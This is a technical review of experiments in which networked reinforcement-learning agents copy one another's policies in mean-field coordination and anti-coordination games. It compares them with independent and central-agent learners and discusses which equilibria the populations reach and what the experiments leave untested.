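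It also matters whether the best equilibrium gives the highest total payoff possible in the game. Liu and colleagues calculate the highest total payoff that players can achieve at each level of exploitability when a shared signal can coordinate them. They call this the *exploitability welfare frontier*. In their prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 0.4 at zero exploitability. It rises to 1.0 at an exploitability of 0.1, which the players can achieve by letting a random signal decide which of them defects. In the stag hunt, allowing more exploitability does not raise the total, because all-stag is already an equilibrium and has the highest total. A poor return in the stag hunt therefore means that the players failed to reach the best equilibrium, while in the prisoner's dilemma it may be the most that self-interested players can sustain.

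The most direct evidence about which equilibrium agents reach is a count of how many repeated runs end at each one. Average payoffs can obscure this split. If ten populations play the stag hunt and five end at stag and five at hare, the average payoff is 8, which none of them earned. Benjamin and Abate's graphs for the table-based experiments show the mean and a band of two standard deviations on either side. For these ten runs, the band would extend from 6 to 10, although no hunter can earn more than 9.

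For the cluster and target tasks, the useful measure is the number of runs in which the whole population ends up in one place, no matter which place. Ten runs for each type of learner would reveal only large differences. If two types were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least as large as seven successes to three would still occur about 18% of the time.

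## Experiments: networked, independent and central learners in mean-field games

Benjamin and Abate give each kind of population the same learning method and vary how policies pass between agents. The comparisons can therefore help separate two benefits of copying: agreement and the choice of better updates. If networked agents beat independent learners but only match central-agent learners, the benefit probably comes mostly from agreement. If they beat both, choosing between updates is probably helping too.

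### The table-based experiments

Benjamin and Abate first put 250 agents on an 8×8 or 16×16 grid, where each agent could stay in place or move one cell in any of four directions. They ran each kind of population ten times with different random seeds. Networked agents had one communication round per iteration and a broadcast radius between 0.2 and 1.0.

The researchers deliberately chose settings near the low end of those they had tried. On the small grid, for example, agents learned from 500 steps per iteration, after tests with values from 300 to 3,000. The researchers wanted to show that networked agents can cope with little data. These agents' lead over independent learners grew as data became scarcer, so the main results come from conditions that favour networked agents.

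The cluster task uses the logarithmic reward described earlier. In the target task, an agent that shares one of the four corner targets with at least one other agent gets a reward equal to the fraction of the population on that target. All other agents get −1. After rescaling, the highest possible return in either task is about 10.

The −1 penalty strongly affects returns in the target task. The table shows what 250 agents on the small grid would get if the rescaling is linear. These figures follow from the reward rule and are not experimental results.

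| Arrangement | Average return |
|---|---|
| Everyone moving at random | 0.3 |
| Split evenly between four targets | 6.3 |
| Split evenly between two targets | 7.5 |
| Everyone at one target | 10 |

About three-fifths of the possible improvement comes from learning to stay on any target. A higher return can therefore mean that more agents have found a target, even if they haven't agreed on one.

Benjamin and Abate present their results in graphs and written descriptions, without tables of final values. The descriptions show which populations did better, but seldom by how much. When they call a difference "significant", they are comparing curves and do not report a statistical test. The bands around the curves are often wide. Benjamin attributes this to rough estimates of the Q-function, and notes that central-agent populations usually varied at least as much as networked ones. Independent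 learners varied little because in most cases they hardly improved.

### Results on the small grid

In the cluster task, independent learners made almost no progress. Networked agents did much better, and at every radius except 0.2 their return and exploitability were similar to those of the central-agent population.

In the target task, networked agents had higher returns than independent learners and generally lower exploitability. The exception was a radius of 0.2, where exploitability ended about the same but return was much higher. Benjamin and Abate interpret this result as a "preferable" equilibrium. In his thesis, Benjamin writes more cautiously that communication might help agents find such an equilibrium.

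Two situations could produce this pattern. One is that both populations had settled on targets but were split between them, with the networked population less evenly split. The penalty makes such splits hard to undo. If agents occupy two neighbouring targets, which are seven steps apart on this grid, an agent in the smaller group gains by walking to the larger one only if its own group has less than about 4% of the population. Most splits are therefore equilibria, and those with a larger majority give agents a higher average reward. If this is what happened, the networked population's equilibrium is correctly described as "preferable".

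Alternatively, many independent learners may still have been moving at random. In such a population, an agent could get a return of about 5 by standing on a target, because other agents would often be there too. The independent learners would therefore not be at an equilibrium. A thorough search for a better response would find this gain, so a low exploitability estimate would mean that the search had failed.

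Benjamin thinks the independent learners most likely earned low returns across the experiments because they wandered, never forming a crowd large enough to make one meeting place more rewarding than another. However, his description of a later test implies that they made some progress in the target task, so some agents may have settled while others wandered. Counting the agents at each target at the end of every run would show whether some had settled.

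Benjamin and Abate cite a target experiment as another example of higher returns at similar exploitability, but according to its caption, networked agents had no advantage. In the thesis, Benjamin replaces this example with a cluster experiment on the larger grid, which is described consistently.

Central-agent populations did not always reach the maximum return either. Benjamin suggests that their policies kept switching between meeting places. When populations gathered, they chose different corners in different runs. They usually chose a corner even in the cluster task, where they could gather in any cell.

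In the long run, agents that move at random spend equal time in every cell. Three of the five actions keep an agent in a corner, so each visit there lasts longer, but agents arrive less often and the two effects cancel out. Random movement therefore doesn't explain the preference for corners, although he argues that it does. Corners probably matter more once policies start to favour particular directions, because the walls then stop agents there.

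### Results on the larger grid

In the cluster task on the 16×16 grid, networked agents at every radius did about as well as the central-agent population. Independent learners had similar exploitability but did not raise their returns. Here it is more reasonable to say that they were at a poor equilibrium, because an evenly spread population is close to an equilibrium in this task.

The target results were weaker. Only agents with the two largest radii, 0.8 and 1.0, beat independent learners, and the rest did about as well as them. Benjamin expects larger differences between radii in a less densely populated grid. But the radius grows with the grid, so lower density does not leave agents with fewer neighbours. If agents were evenly spread, one near the middle with a radius of 0.2 would hear from about 60 others on the larger grid and about 35 on the smaller one.

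Distance is a more likely explanation. Neighbouring targets are now 15 steps apart, and agents incur a penalty at every step between them. An agent that has company at one target therefore never gains by walking to another, even if nearly everyone else is there. Once the population has split, agents that learn only from their own rewards have no reason to reunite.

Copying can overcome this obstacle, because an agent that adopts a higher-scoring policy doesn't consider whether the walk is worthwhile. But it must first receive that policy, and only the two radii that succeeded are long enough for groups at neighbouring targets to exchange policies directly. The proportions are the same on the 8×8 grid, yet smaller radii also helped there. Agents had less far to travel on that grid, so they may have mixed more before they settled.

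### When copying is nearly random

To test whether their temperature schedule matters, Benjamin and Abate also fixed the adoption temperature at 100. Because no return can exceed about 10, agents then choose almost at random.

In the target task, networked agents then did no better than independent learners. In the cluster task, networked agents still earned higher returns than independent learners at several radii, with similar exploitability, but they no longer matched the central-agent population.

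A high temperature also makes agreement much slower, so these results don't clearly show that choosing good policies is essential in the target task while agreement is enough to help in the cluster task. If all 250 agents can hear one another and the temperature is near zero, they all adopt the same policy in one round. If they instead choose at random, any two agents have only a 1 in 250 chance of copying the same policy in a given round. After 200 iterations, the chance that the two agents' policies descend from a common one is still only about 55%, and each agent has been changing its own copy in the meantime.

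A cleaner test would keep the temperature near zero but replace the estimated returns with random scores, so that the agents still agreed, but on an arbitrary policy. Benjamin and Abate point out that a population that always adopts one arbitrary agent's policy is like a central-agent population whose central agent changes between iterations, so the ordinary central-agent results are a rough substitute for this test. In the table-based experiments, central-agent populations generally did about as well as networked ones, which suggests that most of the benefit came from agreement.

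Copying also helps only when there is something worth copying, and no population learned noticeably without the replay buffer. Training more slowly with many more samples might have worked, but Benjamin estimates that it could have taken weeks on an ordinary computer.

### When updates fail

In one robustness test, every learner had a 50% chance of failing to update its policy in each iteration. When the central agent fails, nobody's policy changes, so a central-agent population should learn at about half its usual speed. A networked agent can copy a neighbour whose update succeeded. The chance that an agent and all its neighbours fail together is about 3% with four neighbours and about one in two billion with 30. The agents aren't told whose update succeeded, so they still depend on the scores to find an improved policy.

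In the cluster task, Benjamin and Abate found that networked agents beat the other two populations. The central-agent population learned more slowly than before, and the independent learners hardly improved. In the target task, networked agents at every radius beat independent learners and learned faster than the central-agent population for long periods.

The advantage over central-agent learning in this test comes from redundancy. A central server could get much of the same advantage by switching to another agent whenever one failed.

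### When new agents arrive

In the other robustness test, 50 agents learned for 300 iterations before another 200 joined. In the cluster task, networked populations did at least as well as the central-agent population. Before the newcomers arrived, all populations had lower returns than in the main experiment with 250 agents.

Benjamin attributes this to the larger error of the mean-field approximation in small populations. But the rescaling of rewards would lower the returns even without this error. An even split between two cells scores about 8.7 with 250 agents but only 8.2 with 50.

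In the target task, the newcomers badly disrupted the independent learners. Networked agents recovered quickly, and at a radius of 1.0 they showed no disturbance. The central-agent population took a long time to recover.

Benjamin and Abate attribute the result to networked agents quickly passing their learned policies to the newcomers. This explains the advantage over independent learners, but it does not clearly explain the advantage over central-agent populations, where newcomers also receive a trained policy at the next update. The central agent may have produced poor updates while surrounded by untrained agents, and everyone had to adopt them, whereas networked agents could reject an update that scored badly.

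The timing probably helped the networked agents too. These runs lasted 400 iterations, and under the published schedule the temperature at iteration 300 is about one-millionth. Agents then almost always choose the policy with the highest score they receive, so a good policy can spread even if most agents are untrained. From iteration 371, the temperature is at least 100. If the newcomers had arrived then, four-fifths of the policies in circulation would have been untrained, and agents would have chosen between them almost at random.

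### Neural networks and larger grids

In the later experiments, agents stored their policies in neural networks, which allowed Benjamin and Abate to use much larger grids. They used 500 agents, ran each population ten times and again had one communication round per iteration. The table summarises the descriptions in the 2026 paper and its 2024 version.

| Task | Grid | Networked return compared with independent | Networked return compared with central-agent | Exploitability |
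|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 100×100 | Higher | Higher | Similar |
| Target agreement | 50×50 | Higher | Higher | Similar, or networked lower |
| Cluster | 100×100 | Higher | Higher | Similar |
| Cluster | 50×50 | Higher | Higher except at the smallest radii | Central-agent perhaps lowest |
| Push object | 10×10 | Higher | Higher except at the smallest radius | Little information |
| Evade shark | 10×10 | Higher | Similar | Central-agent apparently lowest |
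| Disperse | 100×100 | Higher | Higher | Networked lowest |

On both large grids, the central-agent population hardly improved in the target task, although it had generally kept up with networked agents in the table-based experiments. It did learn in the cluster task, but performed worse on the 100×100 grid than on the 50×50 grid. Networked agents performed no worse on the larger grid and needed well under 100 iterations, while table-based agents had needed about 200 on a 16×16 grid.

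A single agent's limited experience helps explain this. An agent that moves at random typically ends up only about six cells from where it began after the 50 steps of data it collects per iteration, so a central agent far from the corners may go many iterations without finding a target. If 500 agents are scattered over the 100×100 grid, about ten of them start within six rows and six columns of a target.

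A networked population can spread the policies of whichever agents did best. On this grid, a radius of 0.2 would cover about 28 cells in each direction, so an agent near the middle could hear from roughly 120 others. Agreement alone can't explain these results, because agents in the central-agent population always agree. Compared with the table-based results, these are therefore much better evidence that choosing between updates helps.

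The 100×100 target task also fits the description of a "preferable" equilibrium better than the small task does. If all other agents move at random, an agent standing on a target has another agent there with it only about 5% of the time and would get a return of only about 0.25, even without counting the long walk to the target. The independent learners, which hardly improved, may therefore have been close to an equilibrium, though a very poor one. Networked agents had similar exploitability and much higher returns.

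The 2024 and 2026 versions of Benjamin and Abate's paper differ slightly on exploitability. In the 50×50 target task, they reported in 2024 that networked agents generally had the lowest exploitability, but in 2026 they found no significant differences. In the 50×50 cluster task, they reported in 2024 that the central-agent population had the lowest exploitability, but in 2026 they wrote that it may have been lower, though not significantly.

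This central-agent population also had a lower return than networked agents at almost every radius. Its lower exploitability is weak evidence that it reached a better outcome, because exploitability can rise while a population gathers.

### Pushing an object and evading a shark

The two tasks on the 10×10 grid require agents to respond to how the population is distributed. In "push object", agents surround an object that tends to move away from the side with the most agents. They earn more when they are near it and when it is close to an edge, so they do best if they gather on one side and push together.

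Networked agents at every radius had higher returns than independent learners in this task. According to the 2024 description, they also beat the central-agent population except at the smallest radius. In 2026, Benjamin and Abate said more cautiously that networked agents appeared to do better.

The return mostly measures how close agents stay to the object. Under the formula in Benjamin's thesis, an agent next to the object gets 17 points a step for being there and up to 4 more depending on how close the object is to an edge. Agents that stayed beside an object in the middle of the grid without moving it would still get a return of about 8.1 out of 10. The networked agents may have done better because they learned to approach the object sooner, rather than because they agreed on which side to push. Reporting how long the object took to reach an edge would help separate these explanations.

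In "evade shark", the shark heads for the most crowded cell but occasionally takes a random step. Agents are rewarded for avoiding it and for staying together, and both parts of the reward have the same range. The best outcome is a crowd that keeps moving. Networked agents had higher returns than independent learners at every radius, but only matched the central-agent population. The 2024 version also reports that the central-agent population appeared to have the lowest exploitability. The results for this task don't show that choosing between updates added to the benefit of agreement.

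The populations also had different information about the mean field. The central-agent population received the exact distribution, while networked agents estimated it from what they could see and from their neighbours' head counts. Independent learners couldn't see other cells or receive head counts, so networked agents had better information than they did, as well as the ability to copy policies.

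However, Benjamin and Abate repeated both tasks with agents that received the exact distribution, and the results hardly changed. The one exception was "push object", where networked agents with small radii did slightly worse when they had to estimate the distribution. This suggests that copying policies explains most of the gap between networked and independent agents in these tasks.

### A task that does not reward coordination

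Benjamin and Abate also tested "disperse", a task in which agents gain nothing by gathering. An agent that stays still receives a penalty equal to the share of the population in its cell, while an agent that moves gets −1. On a 100×100 grid, networked agents had higher returns and lower exploitability than both the independent and central learners. They take this as evidence that self-interested agents have a reason to communicate even when the task does not reward them for acting alike.

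Copying makes agents behave alike, but this need not do harm in this task, because agents with the same policy can be in different places and 500 agents scattered over 10,000 cells have plenty of room. A stationary agent gets −0.002 if alone and −0.004 if it shares its cell with one other, compared with −1 if it moves. Nearly all the possible gain therefore comes from learning to stay still, which is the best policy for every agent once they are spread out. Copying can spread that policy quickly. The task would be a harder test of copying if the agents started crowded together, because they would first have to move to different cells.

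## How far policies should spread: cooperative populations and tasks that reward diversity

Benjamin and Abate (2025) tested copying policies on four tasks that reward spreading out and two that reward gathering. Copying helped in the "disperse" task, where agents gained nothing by gathering. They also gave the agents the common goal of raising the whole population's average return.

### A shared goal

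The cooperative version of a mean-field game is called *mean-field control*. Write $I(\pi)$, as before, for the way the population is distributed when everyone follows $\pi$. The two problems then ask for different things:

$$\text{game:}\quad V(\pi^*, I(\pi^*)) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi, I(\pi^*))$$

$$\text{control:}\quad V(\pi^*, I(\pi^*)) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi, I(\pi))$$

In the game, an agent looks for its best policy while the population stays fixed, whereas in the control problem everyone adopts the policy, so the population changes with it. In the cluster task, a population spread evenly over the grid is at an equilibrium of the game but fails at the control problem. Benjamin and Abate therefore report only return in these experiments, where the question is how close a population comes to the best joint outcome.

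Agents can still get stuck at the same poor outcomes. Benjamin also points out that in all six tasks the best joint outcome is the best Nash equilibrium of the corresponding game, so the results are still relevant to whether copying leads agents to better equilibria.

Self-interested agents don't always spread out in the way that is best for the group. In the "beach bar" task, agents want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the penalty for crowding is the logarithm of the share of agents in the cell. Suppose there are only two cells, one at the bar and one a step away. Then 73% of self-interested agents would go to the bar, and this split also gives the highest average reward. If the penalty were instead twice the share, 75% would go to the bar, but the best split for the group would put 62.5% there.

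### Learning from the average, copying by individual score

An agent can't observe the average reward of 500 others, so networked agents estimate it. After each step, every agent broadcasts its reward with an identity number, which prevents double counting. Each agent averages its own reward with those it receives, and learns from this average instead of its own reward. With more communication rounds, agents also pass on the rewards they have collected, so each agent's average includes rewards from agents further away.

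An agent's estimate of the average reward can be biased because neighbours tend to be in similar situations. If three agents in a crowd earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two distant agents earn 0.1 each, the three estimate an average of 0.87, but the true average across all five is 0.56. At a broadcast radius of 1.0, every agent hears all the others, so the estimate is exact.

When agents learn from the population's average reward, it is hard to tell whose actions earned it, which is known as the *credit-assignment problem*. In a population of 500, an agent that raises its own reward from 0 to 1 raises the average by only 0.002. An agent that wanders aimlessly while the others do well will learn that wandering is good.

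Benjamin and Abate therefore have agents choose which policy to copy by comparing the return each agent earned for itself. Using the population's average return would give every policy much the same score. Individual scores help filter out the wanderer's policy, even though its training made that policy look good.

Copying policies by individual score works only if policies that are good for one agent are also good for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Liu and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If half of a large population cooperates, cooperators average 0.3 and defectors 0.6. Copying by individual score would then spread defection and lower the population's average from 0.45 to 0.2.

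### Splitting return into quality and company

To analyse copying, Benjamin and Abate split an agent's return into two parts. One is the policy's own quality, $b(\pi^i)$, which doesn't depend on how many others follow it. In the target task, for example, a policy that never reaches a target has low quality. The other depends on $n_i$, the number of agents that follow exactly the same policy as agent $i$, including itself:

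$$\text{coordination game:}\quad V^i = h\big(b(\pi^i),\, f_c(n_i)\big)$$

$$\text{anti-coordination game:}\quad V^i = h\big(b(\pi^i),\, f_d(N - n_i)\big)$$

The function $h$ combines the two parts and rises with both. In a coordination game, $f_c$ rises as more agents share the policy. In an *anti-coordination game*, $f_d$ rises as more agents follow different policies.

This definition of a coordination game excludes the stag hunt. Under it, a policy that earns more than another when each has a single follower must have higher quality, so it must also earn more when everyone follows it. In the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a lone hare hunter gets at least 7, but each player gets 9 if everyone hunts stag and only 7 if everyone hunts hare. The theorems based on this definition therefore don't apply to the game in which copying is most likely to spread the wrong policy.

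### Three theorems

The theorems compare populations after a single policy update. They all assume that the updated policies differ from one another and that the scores rank them correctly.

If copying leaves the networked population with a single policy, its expected return is at least as high as that of a central-agent population in both kinds of game. When agents measure their scores, each policy has one follower, so a higher score must reflect higher quality. After copying, each population follows a single policy, so their expected returns can differ only because of policy quality. The proof also assumes that networked agents estimate the average reward and the mean field accurately, and that policies keep the same ranking in an infinite population.

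In coordination games, one round of copying policies is enough to give a networked population an expected return at least as high as that of independent learners. Copying raises the average quality of the policies and makes the agents more alike, and both effects increase return.

**Networked and independent learners in anti-coordination games.** The same result holds here, but copying now has a cost because it reduces diversity. The proof needs a further assumption, that any gain in quality outweighs any loss of diversity:

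$$h(b + \Delta b,\; f_d - \Delta f_d) > h(b, f_d) \quad \text{for all } \Delta b > 0,\ \Delta f_d > 0.$$

In 2025, Benjamin and Abate stated all three results as strict improvements. In his thesis, Benjamin weakens them to "at least as high", with a strict improvement if the policies are not all equal in quality.

The extra assumption is very demanding if taken literally, because even the smallest gain in quality would have to make up for the largest loss of diversity. If return changes smoothly with quality, the assumption can hold only when diversity doesn't matter at all. Benjamin defends it by pointing out that agents in these tasks get no reward for diversity until they have learned to stay still, and in some tasks to stay in the right place. He adds the condition that agents have not yet reached the highest possible quality.

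To rule out cases where a poor policy scores well because many agents already share it, Benjamin assumes that all the policies differ. Neural networks trained on different experience will almost always differ slightly, so the assumption nearly always holds as written. But 300 agents with slightly different networks can still all head for the same target and raise one another's scores, so the assumption doesn't exclude the problem it was meant to exclude.

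### Six tasks

Benjamin and Abate put 500 agents on a 20×20 grid and ran each population five times. In each of 150 iterations, an agent collected 20 steps of experience, made 20 training updates and scored its policy over another 20 steps. Networked agents had one communication round per iteration.

| Task | What earns a high reward | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Sharing a cell with many others | Everyone in one cell |
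| Target selection | Sharing a corner target with many others | Everyone at one target |
| Disperse | Staying still in an uncrowded cell | An even spread over the grid |
| Target coverage | Staying still at an uncrowded corner target | A quarter of the agents at each target |
| Beach bar | Staying still near the bar, away from crowds | A crowd that thins with distance from the bar |
| Shape formation | Staying still on an uncrowded part of a ring | An even spread around the ring |

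Networked agents at every radius had higher returns than independent learners in all six tasks. Independent learners hardly improved, if at all.

In the two coordination tasks, networked agents did better with larger radii, and the central-agent population beat those with radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In the four anti-coordination tasks, networked agents at every radius beat the central-agent population, which hardly improved and, in shape formation, did worse than independent learners.

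Networked agents' advantage over a central-agent population seems to come from choosing between updates, even though sharing one policy might also make it hard for a central-agent population to spread out. Benjamin and Abate also ran the tasks with an adoption temperature close to zero. At a radius of 1.0, all the networked agents then adopt the same highest-scoring policy in each round, so they are no more diverse than a central-agent population. They still did better than the central-agent population in every task except cluster.

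They did generally earn less than with the usual temperature schedule, and their results varied more, which Benjamin and Abate attribute to inaccurate scores.

In other tests, giving every agent the true average reward or the true mean field helped neither networked nor independent learners. When agents learned only from their own rewards, the central-agent population did much worse in target selection, but networked agents did only slightly worse. The gap between networked and independent learners therefore seems to come mainly from copying policies, and little from the shared goal or the extra information.

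### Why a shorter reach can help

In the anti-coordination tasks, agents with smaller radii generally did better than those with larger ones, most clearly in target coverage. Benjamin and Abate (2025) presented this as a reversal of the order in the coordination tasks, but in the thesis Benjamin writes that the differences are "not necessarily" significant.

He attributes the reversal to a change in what the scores measure. Early in training, agents score well if they have learned to stay still in a suitable place, and everyone benefits from copying their policies. Once most agents have learned this, the highest scores go to agents that happen to be somewhere uncrowded, and copying their policies makes those places crowded.

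Suppose that in target coverage, 40% of the population is at one target and 20% is at each of the other three. Before rescaling, agents at the crowded target get 0.92 a step and the others get 1.61, for an average of 1.33. If everyone copied a policy that led to one of the less crowded targets, they would all end up there and get 0. Benjamin suggests that agents could stop copying once they have learned the basic skill.

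The rewards also help explain why the reversal was clearest in this task. An agent loses 1 point for each step it spends moving or away from a target. Reaching a target raises the reward to 0 if all the agents are at the same target, and spreading evenly over all four targets raises it to 1.39. Spreading out can therefore account for more than half of the possible gain. In disperse, agents that move at random are already well scattered. Stopping raises their reward from −1 to about 5.5, and perfect spacing would add only about 0.4, so they have much less to lose from copying.

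The distance between corners may explain why 0.6 was the dividing line in the coordination tasks. As in the earlier target experiments, only radii of 0.8 and 1.0 link neighbouring corners directly. These links make it easier for separate groups to merge in target selection, but in target coverage they let a policy that leads to one corner draw agents away from the other corners.

Agents with the same policy can still spread out, for example by each walking to the nearest target. Benjamin and Abate expect the benefit of having different policies to disappear as the population grows, because a single policy is enough to reach the best outcome in an infinite population. Someone who wants one policy for millions of agents might therefore prefer full agreement, even if different policies might perform better for these particular 500.

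### More rounds and broken links

If too much copying causes the reversal, extra communication rounds should have a similar effect to a larger radius. With ten rounds per iteration, agents with small radii did almost as well as the rest in the coordination tasks, although their results varied more. In target selection, networked agents at every radius now beat the central-agent population. In target coverage, returns fell slightly for the three smallest radii, as expected under this explanation.

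Increasing the number of rounds to 50 made little further difference. Every networked population still beat the independent learners in every task, so even heavy copying was better than no copying.

Benjamin and Abate also made every communication link fail 90% of the time, including the links from the central agent. The central-agent population now learned more slowly, even in the cluster task, its best. Networked agents did about as well as before. In shape formation, some seemed to do better, though not significantly, while those with the smallest radius did worse.

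Networked agents could withstand losing this many links because they had so many. If the agents were evenly spread, one near the middle of the grid would have about 110 neighbours at a radius of 0.2. It would still hear from about 11 of them after 90% of the links failed, and one good policy among those 11 is enough. The test shows that a dense network tolerates failures, but it is weaker evidence about populations in which each agent has only a few neighbours to begin with.

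### When dense networks settle too early

Wide copying can also do harm when agents gain nothing from being different. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents working on a complex problem, where less successful agents copied more successful ones. Networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run, but agents in poorly connected networks kept exploring different solutions for longer and eventually found better ones.

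Experiments with people have not always supported this prediction. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Mason and Watts found that groups with shorter paths between members earned more, even on complex problems.

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) studied the question with reinforcement learners. Groups of ten agents combined simple elements to make new ones and earned higher rewards for more advanced creations. Each agent worked in its own copy of the environment and shared recorded experience, not policies, with its neighbours.

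In the most revealing task, agents could follow either of two paths to a reasonable reward, but to get the highest reward they had to go partway along both and combine the results. An agent that kept improving on one path would miss the highest reward. The table shows how often at least one member of the group found the best solution.

| Network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0% |
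| Ring | 20% |
| Small world (mostly local links, with a few long ones) | 30% |
| Changing (pairs whose members sometimes visit other groups) | 65% |

Sharing widely gave each agent more varied experience but made the group less varied. The changing network let pairs explore separately and then combine what they found. It performed significantly better than the ring and the fully connected network, but not significantly better than no sharing. In a task with ten paths, only one of which led to the highest reward, the changing network beat every alternative. In a task with a single path, sharing brought no benefit.

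Recent work with language models also favours moderate connection. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Teams in moderately sparse networks answered most accurately, because these networks passed on useful ideas while limiting the spread of mistakes. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on human and AI groups, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that imperfect copying slows agreement, which preserves exploration, but can also distort information.

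The best network density depends on the task and the agents. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) found that, in simulated teams of eight, whether sparse or dense networks did better depended on the limits on the agents' reasoning. In negotiation tasks, according to the paper, dense ties may make agents settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones.

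In most of these studies, an agent's reward does not depend on how many others choose the same solution, so agreement has no value in itself. In Benjamin and Abate's coordination tasks, agreement is valuable and all the meeting places are equally good, so a population loses nothing by settling early on one. A larger radius can therefore help in those tasks but may not help in games where some equilibria are better than others.

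Suppose again, as in the earlier example, that one target is twice as rewarding as the other and only 30% of the population is at the better one. With a large radius and a low temperature, everyone copies the majority and gets 1 a step, when they could have had 2. With a radius too small to link the two groups, 30% stay at the better target, but the average return stays at 0.67. Keeping the groups apart preserves the better option but lowers the return for now, and it leads to a higher return only if the smaller group passes the one-third threshold before the two groups begin to copy each other.

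## What the experiments leave untested

In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, networked populations usually finished with higher returns than independent learners. This is good evidence that copying helps within a fixed amount of training, but weaker evidence that it leads agents to a better equilibrium.

### Faster learning or a better equilibrium?

Many of the independent populations hardly improved on their random starting policies, so they may not have converged by the end of training. Many of the researchers' claims are also about how fast populations learn. For example, Benjamin and Abate conclude from their 2026 theorem that networked populations will increase their returns faster than central-agent ones.

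The runs in the table-based experiments lasted only 200 or 400 iterations, so agents could have been improving too slowly for the learning curves to show it. Suppose an independent learner chooses two actions equally often, and one is worth 0.05 more than the other. With the step size in those experiments, it would choose the better action 55% of the time after 200 iterations and would need 2,000 to choose it every time. In a coordination task, the better action's advantage would also grow as more agents chose it, so the return could stay flat for hundreds of iterations and then rise quickly.

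In the experiments with neural networks, the independent learners probably had too little experience to tell which places were better. Small steps don't explain those results, because the same advantage of 0.05 could make an agent about five times as likely to choose the better action as the other one after a single iteration.

Benjamin replies that the populations appeared to level off at different returns, which suggests that they reached different equilibria rather than just improving at different speeds. This is convincing for populations that clearly improved and then stopped, but less so for a population that never began to improve, because its curve would look the same whether or not it had settled.

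Comparisons between networked populations avoid this problem, since all of them learned. In the cooperative target task, populations with larger radii ended with higher returns, and ten communication rounds nearly closed the gap. Benjamin chose the length of these runs so that most networked populations would level off, so the result supports the idea that wider copying brings together groups that would otherwise stay apart. The table-based target task on the larger grid is less encouraging, because most networked populations only matched the independent learners.

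How quickly agents agree can also affect which equilibrium they reach. Agents that settle at different targets before exchanging policies may later have no reason to move, so agreeing sooner may lead to a better equilibrium.

A cleaner test would start with agents that already know how to reach a target and stay there, with 60% of them at one target and 40% at another. They would only have to learn where to gather. If networked agents then gathered at one target while independent learners stayed split, the difference could not come from one population learning the basic skill sooner.

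The exploitability estimates can't settle the question, because they rely on a lone learner that may fail for the same reasons as an independent population. Benjamin says that the exact best response, which is available in some related studies, was not available here. But the cluster and target tasks are simple enough to calculate one when the population's distribution is roughly steady. The calculation requires one value for each action in each cell. *Value iteration*, a standard method, repeatedly updates each value from the values of the cells that the agent could move to. With a discount factor of 0.9, a hundred passes would leave an error below 0.001.

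### No safe but inferior option

In the cluster and target tasks, no place offers a reward that is reliable regardless of what the other agents do, and the best meeting places are equally good. The tasks therefore test whether a population can agree, but not whether it will take a risk to reach a better equilibrium. Taking that risk is the difficulty in the stag hunt, where copying by score can spread the wrong policy.

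Adding a safe cell would create this conflict. Suppose the grid has one target, where each agent's reward per step equals the share of the population there, and one safe cell, where the reward is 0.5 per step however many agents use it. If everyone gathers at the target, each agent gets 1 per step. Ignoring travel time, the target is better than the safe cell only if more than half the population is there. When agents are evenly spread over an 8×8 grid, each cell holds about 1.6% of them, so agents at the safe cell would score much higher early on, and copying would spread policies that lead there.

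A lower reward at the refuge would make the target easier to reach. Experimenters could vary this reward and record the highest reward at which each kind of population still gathered at the target. Comparing these values would directly measure how much communication helps agents overcome risk.

Benjamin chose the two tasks partly because it is easy to see whether agents have learned suitable behaviour. Some practical problems have a similar structure. Benjamin and Abate suggest, for example, synchronising a network of sensors, which may need to share a common time, but it doesn't matter which.

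They also suggest vehicle platooning, in which vehicles travel close together as a group. This may be more like a stag hunt, because a lorry that waits for a platoon loses time if the platoon never forms, while a lorry that drives alone takes no such risk.

The tasks also do not include conflicts like the battle of the sexes, because all the agents have the same reward rule and none has a lasting preference for one meeting place over another.

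### A stronger central learner

The central-agent baseline wastes most of the population's data. On the small grid, 250 agents each take 500 steps per iteration, but the central agent learns only from its own 500, an average of about 1.6 steps for each of the 320 combinations of cell and action. Pooling all 125,000 steps would give about 390 for each and, if the samples were independent, would make the estimates about 16 times as precise. In the neural-network experiments on the large grids, the central agent learns from 50 of the 25,000 steps.

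Benjamin explains that observing every agent's actions would generally make computation infeasible. This is a good reason not to learn a separate response to every combination of actions, but pooling experience doesn't require that. Because the agents are interchangeable, a server could treat each agent's experience as more data about the same policy. In the 2026 experiments where policies depend on the mean field, the central agent already relies on information about everyone, since it receives the population's exact distribution.

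A central learner with pooled data could estimate more accurately which target was most crowded, then send everyone there. But more data, like longer evaluations, would not help in a stag hunt where most hunters hunted hare.

A server could also send out the highest-scoring policy, as a fully linked network does when the adoption temperature is close to zero. Such networks beat the ordinary central-agent population in five of the six cooperative tasks, so a server with the same selection step would probably have beaten it too.

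Benjamin and Abate attribute the network's faster learning to computing many possible updates in parallel and spreading the best. Its advantage over the central baseline is therefore mainly evidence that comparing updates helps, and agents can compare updates with or without a centre. Still, a network has the practical benefit that it can keep working when one machine fails.

A server could go further and have the whole population try one policy at a time. In Aumann's stag hunt, everyone would get 9 while trying stag and 7 while trying hare, so the server would choose stag. These trials would measure each policy's return when everyone follows it, and the 2026 theorem requires scores that rank policies correctly by that return. Self-interested hunters would also have a reason to take part, because a hunter who expects everyone else to follow the instruction does best by following it too.

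A normal iteration on the small grid takes about 600 steps. Trying all 250 policies for 100 steps each would take 25,000, while trying ten would take 1,000. The server should choose those ten at random, because the ten highest scorers might all be hare hunters. If 60% of the population hunted stag, a random ten would almost certainly include at least one stag hunter.

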